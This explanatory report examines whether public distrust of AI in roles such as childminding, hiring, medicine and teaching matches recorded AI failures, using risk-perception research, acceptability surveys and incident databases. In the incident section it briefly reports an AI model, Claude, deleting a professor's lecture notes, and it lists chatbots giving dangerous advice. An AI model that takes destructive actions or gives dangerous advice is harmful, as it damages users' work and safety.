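# Does public distrust of AI in specific roles match the ways AI fails?

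## What would it mean for distrust of AI to match its failures?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now tutor students, screen job applicants, read medical scans and keep lonely people company, and the public feels differently about each of these roles. People reject a robot that looks after a child far more firmly than one that gives a lecture. Yet robot childcare hardly exists, and much of the harm people have reported from AI so far comes from ordinary chatbots, programs that converse in text or speech. Whether people are worried about the wrong machine, as this suggests, depends on what we compare, so we need to define a few terms first.

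A role is a job or function that AI might fill, such as teacher, carer or recruiter. It is distinct from the AI system itself, since a person may welcome a chatbot as a tutor but refuse the same chatbot as a confidant. Distrust means unwillingness to let AI fill a role. Survey researchers measure it as low acceptability, discomfort, fear or opposition, which differ slightly. Someone can feel uneasy about a robot nurse without wanting a ban, for example. An incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, so incident counts leave out unreported harms. A failure mode is a recurring way in which an AI system, or the people using it, goes wrong. This includes human errors, such as a doctor accepting an AI system's wrong reading of a scan without checking it. Exposure is how much AI is used in a role.

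### Three kinds of match

Distrust of AI can match its failures in several senses, which are easily confused. A ranking match means that the roles people distrust most are the ones where AI does the most harm. A reason match means that the failures people expect in a role are the ones that happen there. A level match is stricter than a ranking match because it requires distrust to be proportional to the rate and severity of harm.

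Suppose a survey and a perfect set of accident records gave these figures, all of them invented, for harms of equal severity:

| Role | People who would refuse AI | Harms per million uses | What people fear | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childminder | 80% | 300 | The robot drops the baby | Strangers watch the camera feed |
| Recruiter | 60% | 30 | Bias against some applicants | Bias against some applicants |
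| Lecturer | 40% | 3 | False facts | False facts |

Distrust passes the ranking test because childminding ranks first and lecturing last for both harm and refusal. It fails the level test because harm is a hundred times as frequent in childminding as in lecturing, but refusal is only twice as common. The result of the reason test varies by role. People distrust AI for the right reasons in hiring and lecturing, but in childminding they fear the wrong harm. A government that acted on their fear would regulate grip strength, which would not stop strangers from watching the children.

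If distrust were strictly proportional to harm, ranking the roles by distrust would give the same order as ranking them by harm, so a level match implies a ranking match. The reverse does not hold, and people can have the right order for the wrong reasons. No survey could show strict proportion, because the share of respondents who distrust AI cannot exceed 100 percent, while the harm rate in one role can be thousands of times the rate in another. In practice, a level match can only mean that large differences in harm go with clearly large differences in distrust.

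### Rates and the human baseline

To rank roles by harm one needs a measure of harm, and the obvious one, a count of incidents, misleads. A role in which AI is everywhere will collect more reports than a role in which AI is rare, even if each single use is safer. The remedy is to divide by exposure:

rate = incidents / exposure

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chatbots produce 200 reports in 100 million uses and childcare robots produce 5 in 10,000. That is 2 reports per million uses for the chatbots (200 / 100,000,000) and 500 per million for the robots (5 / 10,000). The chatbots have 40 times as many reports, but the robots' rate is 250 times the chatbots' rate. Somebody who refused the robot and kept the chatbot would have ranked the two correctly, and the puzzle about distrusting the wrong machine would disappear. A parent choosing a childminder wants the rate, but a ministry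 deciding where to send its inspectors will also want the count.

Failure rates for rare technologies are uncertain. One more report would raise the robots' rate from 500 to 600 per million, and if accidents happen at random, a count of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 160 and 1,170 per million (the usual 95 percent interval). The rate also depends on the unit of exposure. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) illustrated this with driving in *Facts vs. Fears*, a review of how people perceive risk. A fatal accident happened about once in 3.5 million trips, which makes wearing a seat belt seem like wasted effort. Over 50 years and some 40,000 trips, though, the chance of death was 1 percent and the chance of at least one disabling injury was 33 percent. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favorably than people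 who considered single trips. An afternoon with a childcare robot could likewise count as one use, five hours or several hundred exchanges, and comparing a rate per afternoon with a rate per chatbot message tells us little. The formula also ignores severity, so an injured infant and a student who loses a few marks each add one to the count.

Even a sound failure rate for AI has to be compared with the human baseline, meaning how often and how badly the people it would replace fail at the same work. Childminders have accidents, doctors miss tumours and recruiters discriminate. If human childminders had 50 accidents where the invented robot has 500, parents would be right to refuse it. If they had 800, some children would be injured because their parents refused the robot. The baseline has to use the same unit and the same threshold for what gets reported, which is difficult because a robot's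 accident may make the news when a babysitter's would not. It also depends on whom the AI replaces. A chatbot that answers at three in the morning may be replacing a therapist, a friend or nobody.

### How well people judge what kills them

Psychologists were comparing public beliefs about danger with statistics long before chatbots existed. Causes of death suited this work well because death statistics are fairly accurate. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) arranged 41 causes, from botulism to heart disease, in 106 pairs. They asked 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

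On average, the students picked the right cause 71 percent of the time and the League members 77 percent. Both groups were generally right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, and often did badly when the gap was smaller. Strokes killed 85 percent more Americans than all accidents put together, but only 20 percent of the students chose strokes, and on average the students judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly. They also thought asthma was only slightly more deadly than botulism, though it killed over 900 times as many people.

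In a further experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues had 74 students estimate the yearly deaths from each cause directly, after giving them one true figure for reference. The averaged estimates rose with the true numbers, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 in the two groups (on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). But the estimates covered too narrow a range. One group put yearly American deaths from botulism at 379, when the true figure was about 2, and deaths from heart disease at 25,900, when the true figure was 738,000. The estimates came fairly close to a ranking match but nowhere near a level match, a difference that a correlation of 0.9 can obscure.

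The level of people's estimates was also easy to shift. Students who were told that 50,000 people a year die in motor accidents gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes of death than students who were told that 1,000 die by electrocution. Slovic and colleagues described a larger shift in estimates of influenza's death rate. People who estimated the rate directly said 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were first told that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and then estimated how many die, and their answers work out to 6 per 100,000. Any single percentage for distrust of AI is therefore somewhat suspect. The order of roles within one survey is more reliable, because every role gets the same question.

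The 1978 study is better known for another claim, that people overrate dramatic deaths such as homicide and tornadoes and underrate less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspaper coverage was to blame. Their local paper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. But when they warned a new group of students about the effect of publicity, the students' answers did not improve. A similar explanation for distrust of AI might blame films about murderous robots.

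The claim has not held up well, however. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original data together with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. Media coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's judgments showed that bias only in the American data from the 1970s. Across the three datasets, the evidence was between five and seven to one against a bias in judgments. The cases people could recall from their own social circle predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. Pachur worked with ranks, so the reanalysis does not challenge the finding that people's estimates squeeze the scale. If people do rely on cases among their acquaintances, they have some to draw on when they judge chatbots. Hardly anybody knows a family with a robot nanny, so people presumably have to judge robot childcare on some other basis.

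### Dread, unfamiliarity and the experts

One candidate for that something else comes from Paul Slovic, a member of the 1978 team. In his psychometric research, he asked people to rate hazards on numerical scales and looked for patterns in the ratings. For *Rating the Risks*, he and his colleagues recruited students, League members, business and professional people from a service organisation called the Active Club, and a group of experts. Everybody rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies, giving the safest a 10 and scoring the rest in proportion. The students and the League members put nuclear power first, and the Active Club put it eighth. The experts rated nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, and surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier.

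The experts seem to have treated "risk" as another word for yearly deaths. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) gives correlations between risk ratings and actual deaths of 0.92 for Slovic's experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups. To find out what else lay people considered, Slovic's team had them rate each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays, also a radiation technology, were rated as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded. The nine scales reduced to two underlying factors, which later writers describe as dread and unfamiliarity. The team could predict the students' and League members' risk ratings almost perfectly from ratings of dread and deadliness, plus people's own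 guesses at deaths in a normal and a disastrous year.

A childcare robot has much in common with nuclear power on these scales, because it is new, the parent cannot control it from another room, and the child did not choose the risk. A chatbot looks more like an X-ray. If distrust of AI works as Slovic's model suggests, people would firmly reject the robot whatever its accident rate.

Researchers dispute how much the model explains, and the main objection is to its use of averages. Slovic's team averaged all participants' ratings of each hazard, then looked for relationships among the averages. This removes the disagreements between individuals, so the results look tidier than anyone's actual opinions. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, note that most studies in the field used this method and that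 it inflates the relationships they report. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, found that in raw, individual data the model explains only about 20 percent of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45. The drop is smaller in the causes-of-death study, where the correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 for group averages fall to 0.66 and 0.77 for the median individual. Sjöberg later added that the model's many replications are weak evidence for it, since almost all of them share the method, and that novelty has little effect on how people perceive risk, while a sense that a hazard is unnatural seems to matter more.

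Average distrust by role is still enough to test for a ranking match, because that is a claim about roles. But averages don't show why any particular person objects, so testing for a reason match requires evidence of what individual people expect to go wrong.

The contrast between expert and public judgments of risk is weaker than its fame suggests. As Wright and colleagues point out, the claim that experts are more accurate rested largely on Slovic's 15 experts, who are unlikely to have known nuclear power, mountain climbing and spray cans equally well. The lay groups may also have taken "risk" to mean more than deaths, in which case the low correlations between their ratings and actual deaths don't show ignorance. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately than the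 public, or even differently. When Wright's team tested life insurance underwriters against students, the underwriters were better at estimating how many times deadlier one hazard was than another. They were no better at estimating the chance of death directly, and both groups' estimates covered too narrow a range. Wright's team attributed this to a lack of prompt feedback, which weather forecasters get daily but underwriters may wait 20 years for. By that reasoning, AI specialists can't claim to know better than the public how childcare robots will fail, because so few are in use.

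Accurate beliefs about risk may shape people's preferences less than one would expect. Friedman (2014) surveyed 3,000 people in the United States about 100 life-threatening risks. Perceived and actual mortality correlated at 0.82, yet those perceptions explained relatively little of what respondents wanted government to do. Their priorities mainly reflected views about which victims deserve more protection and where government should intervene. Similarly, parents could know that robot nannies have hurt almost nobody and still refuse to use one.

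## In which roles do people distrust AI most, and why?

Most Americans consider a robot nanny unacceptable. For *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 US adults to rate 100 uses of AI, from planning a party to launching nuclear weapons, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). A robot that feeds children and changes their diapers averaged 1.89. Only seven uses scored lower, including launching missiles, sentencing criminals without human review and having a robot deliver a baby.

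Each participant judged 12 uses drawn at random, either all from personal life or all from organisations, which works out at about 70 people per use. They first said how much experience they had of each use. Then they ticked whichever of five descriptions applied to it (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reducing accountability), and finally they rated how acceptable it was. These are the results for eight uses in care, hiring, medicine, teaching and emotional support:

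| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Unnatural | Beneficial | Experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot caring for children | 1.89 | 86% | 78% | 15% | 1.12 |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 51% | 45% | 2.31 |
| Robot caring for an elderly parent | 2.82 | 68% | 55% | 43% | 1.36 |
| Medical advice without a professional | 2.98 | 88% | 23% | 23% | 2.20 |
| AI psychologist as main support | 3.14 | 81% | 42% | 35% | 1.57 |
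| Grading without human review | 3.23 | 52% | 25% | 44% | 1.94 |
| Robot lecturer | 3.72 | 37% | 58% | 53% | 1.32 |
| Emotional support in a crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 58% | 62% | 2.13 |

Only emotional support scored above 4, the neutral midpoint. Each use had few raters, so the small gaps in the middle of the table are weak evidence that people distrust AI recruiters more than robot carers for the elderly. The 2.36-point gap between the childcare robot and emotional support is more meaningful, because it is half the distance between the least and the most acceptable of all 100 uses.

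Scores also depend on how much the item leaves to the machine. An AI psychologist as somebody's main source of support scored more than a point lower than AI emotional support in a crisis, though in both cases a distressed person is confiding in a machine. In medicine, participants gave 1.75 to a robot that delivers babies, 1.90 to robot surgery with no doctor present, 3.75 to AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency and 4.89 to AI in drug discovery. That range is wider than the whole table's, so no single score can represent distrust of AI in medicine.

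Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) similarly report in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, that people tend to support AI that extends what humans can do and are more sceptical when it replaces human judgement or threatens their rights. People make similar distinctions within their own jobs. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they hand to AI. One academic would let it find the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because the lecture would then no longer be her contribution.

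### What lowers the childcare score

Eriksson and colleagues tried to explain the acceptability scores from the five descriptions. They had tested 12 possible moral concerns on 120 people and kept the five that best predicted acceptability. In the main analysis, they predicted each use's average acceptability from the share of people who ticked each description, weighting the descriptions to fit the scores of the other 99 uses. The predictions accounted for 91.4 percent of the variance in average acceptability, compared with 69.6 percent when they used only risk and benefit, so those two descriptions leave out a good deal of what people object to.

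The team also calculated separate weights for personal and organisational uses, and with these we can take a score apart. For an organisational use the equation is

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

where each word stands for the share of people who ticked it. For hiring without human review, the shares were 0.64 for risky, 0.45 for beneficial, 0.27 for dishonest, 0.51 for unnatural and 0.68 for reduced accountability. That gives

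5.92 − 1.05 + 0.47 − 0.61 − 1.34 − 0.67 = 2.72

which is almost exactly the observed 2.73. Childcare belongs to the personal uses, for which the weights are different:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risky + 2.72 × beneficial − 1.16 × dishonest − 1.59 × unnatural − 0.11 × reduces accountability

For the childcare robot, the shares were 0.86, 0.15, 0.11, 0.78 and 0.47, and the predicted score is 1.99, slightly above the observed 1.89. Unnaturalness lowers the predicted score by 1.24 points (1.59 × 0.78) and risk by only 0.89 (1.04 × 0.86), even though more people called the robot risky than unnatural.

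People consider medical advice about as risky as the childcare robot, but it scored over a point higher. According to the equation, nearly three-quarters of the predicted gap comes from unnaturalness, and only 23 percent of people called medical advice unnatural. A romantic relationship with a robot scored 1.89, the same as the childcare robot. Only 42 percent of people called it risky, but 97 percent called it unnatural. This agrees with Sjöberg's point about unnatural hazards.

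Unnaturalness doesn't explain everything, though, since a majority also ticked it for emotional support, the most acceptable use in the table. In the equation, emotional support scores 2.22 points above the childcare robot, with 1.28 of those points coming from perceived benefit, 0.51 from risk and 0.32 from unnaturalness. The equation's starting value of 3.90 also means that a personal use can't rise above neutral unless at least some people think it benefits somebody. Most people saw a benefit in letting a person in crisis talk to a machine at night, but only 15 percent saw any in the childcare robot, perhaps because they pictured parents who could look after the child themselves.

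All these figures come from people who ticked the descriptions and rated acceptability in the same sitting. Their answers to one predict their answers to the other, but this doesn't mean that people reject the robot because it seems unnatural. Someone who is repelled by the idea may tick every unflattering description to justify the reaction, and "unnatural" may be little more than another way to express dislike.

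Eriksson and colleagues tested for this problem. For each use, they separated people who found it acceptable from those who found it unacceptable and averaged the two groups' ticks, so that a use could not look risky merely because many people opposed it. The five descriptions still predicted 46.6 percent of the variance in acceptability. The team considers this strong support, but it is about half the original figure and slightly below the 50 percent threshold they had set in advance for their main test.

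Supporters and opponents largely agreed about which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) and agreed somewhat less about which were more unnatural (0.55), but they hardly agreed about which were more beneficial (0.20). People may therefore see a benefit partly because they already approve of the use, which weakens the explanation from benefit more than the others. The apparent 1.28-point difference between emotional support and childcare could partly result from the preference it is meant to explain.

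The 91.4 percent refers to averages. Differences between uses accounted for only 36.7 percent of the variation in individual ratings, so even a perfect model of the averages would leave most of that variation unexplained. Also, a tick beside "risky" doesn't identify the risk, so the data provide little evidence about which failures people expect.

### Traits that a job needs and AI seems to lack

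Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific explanation in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative someone in each job should be. After watching a one-minute video about AI, they used the same scale to rate how much of each trait AI could ever have, and how afraid they were of AI in each job.

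For each person and job, the researchers then counted matches, the traits on which the person thought AI could reach the level the job required. If someone thinks a care worker's warmth should be 90 and AI could manage 40 at most, warmth is not a match. If she also wants 70 for intelligence and thinks AI could reach 95, intelligence is a match. Dong and colleagues expected people to be more afraid of AI in jobs with fewer matches.

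People feared AI judges most or second most in all 20 countries, and AI journalists least or second least in 17. Fear of AI doctors, care workers and managers generally fell in between, but differed significantly among the three. Across countries, people tended to want warmth from care workers, sincerity from doctors and fairness from judges. Average fear across the six jobs was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at over 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at under 53.

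The prediction held, but the effect was small. Each additional matched trait went with about one point less fear, so a machine that matched all eight traits would be only about eight points less frightening than one that matched none. When Dong and colleagues averaged the answers by country and job, the number of matches explained 40 percent of the variance in fear, compared with 0.4 percent among individuals. Averaging also made Slovic's results look tidier, but its effect is far stronger here. The number of matches helps to predict how a country will feel about AI in a given job, but it explains almost none of the difference in fear between one person and another.

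The model's predictions also went in the wrong direction in China, Japan and Turkey, and it underestimated fear of AI judges almost everywhere. Dong and colleagues conclude that something other than the eight traits drives that fear. Lack of accountability is a plausible cause, since 62 percent of Eriksson's participants thought that leaving criminal sentences to AI would reduce accountability. Even a perfectly fair and intelligent AI judge could leave a convicted person with nobody to blame for a wrong sentence.

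As Dong and colleagues point out, most people have not yet seen AI in these occupations, so their fear often can't come from watching it make mistakes. Few can judge from cases among their acquaintances either, as people in Pachur's data seem to have done. A country's exposure to AI made no obvious difference. An index of how widely countries implement, fund and develop AI had no significant correlation with fear in any of the six jobs, and the United States, which leads that index, was among the three most fearful countries. However, the study covered only twenty countries, too few to rule out a modest effect.

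The researchers caution that their survey may overstate fear, because asking only about fear may encourage it. They also left out other possible causes, such as worries about privacy and job loss, so some of the fear attributed to traits in the model may come from those causes instead.

### Objections that better AI would remove

If distrust doesn't come from seeing AI fail, seeing AI succeed may not remove it. A performance objection would fade if AI did the job well. For example, a sufficiently accurate system should satisfy someone who rejects AI medical advice because it might be wrong. A principle objection would remain however well AI did the job. The distinction matters for a level match because only performance objections should rise and fall with the rate of harm.

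Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tried to measure the two separately. They asked 2,357 American adults, recruited with quotas to match the census, to each judge ten occupations drawn at random from 940. According to Downes and colleagues, participants read an official job description and said whether AI, with its current abilities, should take over the core tasks. They then answered again while imagining AI that outperforms humans in the job at a much lower cost.

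A majority supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with current AI and 58 percent with the imagined, better AI. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (SUFE Academic Newsletter, 2026) puts support for using current AI to aid human workers at 94 percent. Only the AI's performance and price changed between the two automation questions, so Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is based on AI's performance.

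To find the principle objections, they asked people how far they agreed with seven statements, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". The average answer gave each occupation a repugnance score from 1 to 7. The highest and lowest scores were as follows:

| Highest-scoring occupations | Score (1–7) | Lowest-scoring occupations | Score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
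| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

About 12 percent of the occupations scored clearly above the midpoint of 4, and Friis and Riley treat these as morally off limits. Athletes are a clear example, because a robot sprinter would presumably win every race but there would be no point in watching. That objection has nothing to do with harm, so no record of incidents could confirm or refute it. Childcare has a repugnance score nearly as high as that of the clergy, but most people also consider a childcare robot dangerous, so they seem to hold both objections.

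If 58 percent of occupations gain majority support for automation once AI is better and cheaper, 42 percent do not. Only 12 percent are morally off limits, so roughly 30 percent lack majority support even though people don't find automating them clearly repugnant. The SUFE article gives nuclear reactor operators and bakers as examples of jobs that people hesitate to hand over even to a superior AI. Some of this resistance may come from a wish to protect livelihoods rather than from fear of failure or a moral taboo. Friis and Riley report that the occupations people protect tend to pay more.

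The 12 percent figure depends partly on sample size. Friis and Riley collected 23,570 ratings for 940 occupations, or about 25 each, and they count an occupation as off limits only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval around its score lies above 4. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is my guess for a seven-point scale, that interval extends about 0.6 points in each direction, so an occupation needs an average of roughly 4.6 to qualify. With ten times as many raters, some occupations now classed as ambivalent would become off limits and others would become permitted.

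People asked to imagine a better machine may also be unable to do so. A mother told to suppose that AI outperforms childcare workers may still doubt that it could comfort a frightened toddler, and answer with that doubt in mind. Her doubt is about performance, but the survey would count it as an objection in principle. For some roles, it is unclear what outperforming people would even mean. If part of a carer's job is to care about the child, and a machine can't care about anybody, then no machine can do the whole job well, however safe it is. The warmth that Dong's participants wanted from care workers could be a performance requirement or a matter of principle, depending on whether convincingly warm behaviour is enough.

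People's own explanations still support the distinction. For *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025), 197 people wrote down why a given AI system should or should not exist, and what would change their minds. Each person considered five uses, either professional ones such as lawyer and elementary school teacher or personal ones in health. The researchers used a language model, checked against human coders, to help sort the answers into cost-benefit reasoning (such as "it would save time") and reasoning from rules (such as that a human simply ought to do the job). Rules were more common when people rejected a use, and some concerned a need for humanness, either for empathy or for human contact. Nobody had asked these participants to imagine a perfect machine, so such a request can't explain their principles.

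### Would opponents change their minds?

While Friis and Riley counted occupations, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a psychology preprint, reports the share of people who oppose AI outright. In representative American samples, this ranged from 6 to 44 percent, depending on the application. Most of these opponents said their view would not change even if AI proved safe and beneficial. They also tended to say that using AI was wrong everywhere and in any amount. The researchers regard such answers as signs of moral conviction rather than a calculation of risks and benefits.

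This finding covers only opponents, who are a minority for every application in those samples. The people whom no evidence would move could be little more than 3 percent of the population where 6 percent oppose a use, and are at least 22 percent where 44 percent oppose it. The pattern was not universal even among opponents. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in only three of the four applications it covered, namely AI art, AI companionship and legal AI.

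People who objected to one application tended to object to the others. In the team's statistical models, a single general attitude described people's moral reactions better than a separate attitude to each application did. This is consistent with the differences between roles described so far, because a general attitude can make one person more opposed to AI than another even when the role leads both to dislike the same uses most. Two people may agree that a robot nanny is worse than a robot lecturer, although one would ban both and the other neither.

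In the preprint, people who moralised AI usually defended their opposition in practical terms. This suggests that some people who call a use of AI risky would still oppose it if engineers removed the risk, so the fears people report in surveys may be a poor guide to what would satisfy them. Those fears may still be sincere and correct. A person can believe that machines should never raise children and also believe, correctly, that a particular machine is unsafe.

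It is easy to say that no evidence would change one's mind, so it helps to know whether saying so predicts behaviour. For *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days after the earlier surveys and gave them a task, which an earlier abstract of the paper identifies as grading. Participants could use AI, and it would have been to their advantage. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used it 42 percent less, so people evidently acted on their attitude even when this put them at a disadvantage.

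That is good evidence that the attitude is real and lasting, but weaker evidence that it would survive contrary evidence, because nobody proved to the opponents that AI was safe and beneficial and then asked them again. A grading task is also very different from leaving an infant with a robot.

Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI in general were somewhat more accepting of its use (a correlation of 0.22). For experience with the specific use, the typical correlation was 0.34 among personal uses and 0.21 among organisational ones, and it was positive for nearly all uses. This suggests, indirectly, that objections can respond to evidence, because people who have used AI in a role have seen how it performs there. Experienced people saw more benefit, less risk and less dishonesty. They were also less likely to call a use unnatural, which is surprising if that word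 expresses a fixed principle. On average, the five descriptions accounted for 44 percent of the link between experience and acceptance.

An alternative explanation is that people who already approve of AI are the ones who try it. Organisational uses allow a partial test, because customers and employees often have no say in whether a company uses AI. The correlation for these uses is lower but doesn't disappear, which suggests that self-selection explains some of the link in personal life. Still, a correlation of 0.21 corresponds to only about 4 percent of the variance in acceptance. To separate self-selection from the effect of use, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they first use an AI system until well after, and ideally assign the system at random.

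Eriksson's team also compared uses with each other and found a much stronger link. Within each domain, the uses that people had more experience with tended to be more acceptable, with correlations of about 0.7. The team suggests a feedback loop in which people adopt what they find acceptable and then come to accept it more. If so, distrust could shrink in roles where AI spreads for reasons that have little to do with its safety record, and stay high where hardly anyone tries it.

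The eight uses in the first table fit this pattern less well. The correlation between experience and acceptability among them is only about 0.36, though eight cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hiring is the main exception, with the highest experience rating of the eight and the second-lowest acceptability. Perhaps those who encounter AI in hiring are mostly applicants, who did not choose it and often get only a rejection from it. This case fits Riley's warning, quoted in the SUFE article, that people may be less comfortable with automation once it happens and they have more at stake. We can't yet tell whether the warning applies to the childcare robot. Its average experience rating was 1.12 on a scale that begins at 1, so almost none of the people who rejected it had ever come across one.

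## What do records of AI failures count, and what do they miss?

To check distrust that doesn't come from experience, we need outside records of AI failures. Volunteers, international bodies and regulators keep several, but their criteria for inclusion differ. In mid-November 2026, the highest-numbered case on the front page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, was Incident 1828. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, listed about 18,935 entries. Much of the tenfold gap comes from how each one adds cases.

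### How an event becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anybody can submit a report, usually a news article. Volunteer editors review it and attach it to an incident, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident. In January 2025 the database held 4,406 reports grouped into 869 incidents (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Model Risk Catalog*).

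Editors also search for cases themselves. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. At least 15 are from Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because fake election videos from there had led Atherton, an editor of the database, to search back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The batch also includes an alleged injury during sinus surgery in May 2023, which was added three years later. Late additions like this keep changing the yearly totals, as Our World in Data notes in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

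The OECD's monitor takes its cases from news coverage, not from submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service scans over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, where AI led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could; and unrelated news. The harm may be to health, property, communities, the environment, critical infrastructure or legal rights. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage of it is likely to become a separate entry.

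The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts hazards as well as incidents. Four of its ten entries dated 10 November 2026 described harm that had not happened, including a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, founded by Charlie Pownall, covers controversies as well as incidents. A public dispute over an AI system can therefore qualify even if nobody was hurt, so the repository's total can't be compared with those of the other collections.

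In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have similar duties, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports by device and type of problem. One accident can produce several reports if the hospital, the manufacturer and the patient each file one. A general chatbot that gives medical advice is usually not covered, because it is not regulated as a medical device.

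### Totals by sector

Atherton sorted the 148 incidents from May to July 2026 into ten themes:

| Theme | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
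| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 |
| Public-sector power and automated institutional decisions | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Health, education and care have no theme of their own. The smallest theme combines employment with petrol prices and rents, and only one of its five incidents concerns scoring job applicants. Scams, influence operations and sexual images make up 43 percent of the batch, and in most of those cases a person used AI to deceive or abuse others. In these cases the AI was not filling a role such as carer or lecturer, so surveys about roles cover little of the largest groups of recorded harm.

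Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour*, made a more careful count for employment. Ledford downloaded the AI Incident Database in August 2024, searched it for words such as "hiring" and "firing", and judged which results involved harm to workers. Of 721 incidents, 57 (8 percent) did. The word "hiring" appeared in reports on 44 incidents, but only 21 of these involved harm to workers. Others concerned matters such as staffing at AI companies.

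Ledford found 600 entries in the OECD's monitor that listed workers as affected, covering only the United States and 19 months. That is ten times as many as the other database held for the whole world and all years. The monitor's software had marked 35 percent of the 600 as future threats. The share was 69 percent in healthcare and 24 percent in education, so comparing those two sectors' totals would partly mean comparing forecasts with events.

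The OECD does label entries by industry, and its labels include healthcare and education, though Ledford's breakdown has none for childcare or eldercare. An industry label also doesn't show what role the AI had. When Anthropic's model Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later got back, the monitor's software filed the case under education and training. A proposal in Bulgaria to use AI in reviewing disability decisions was filed under healthcare. Neither case is evidence of how AI performs as a teacher or a doctor. Anyone comparing a sector's total with the acceptability scores for a robot lecturer or AI medical advice would first have to check the role of AI in each case.

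### What developers expect and what happens

Researchers can also sort records by what went wrong. Rao's team compared recorded harms with the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Of 461,181 cards in July 2024, only 14 percent had a section on risks, and 96 percent of those sections were exact copies of others. In nearly 53,000 cards, the developer had left the template's request for details in place. The team used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the risks from the rest, then removed duplicates by software and by hand, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

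They sorted the risks and the database's 869 incidents into the same seven categories. For this comparison they kept the developers' duplicates, as a measure of how often developers raise each concern:

| Category | Developers' risk mentions | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
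| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 2% |

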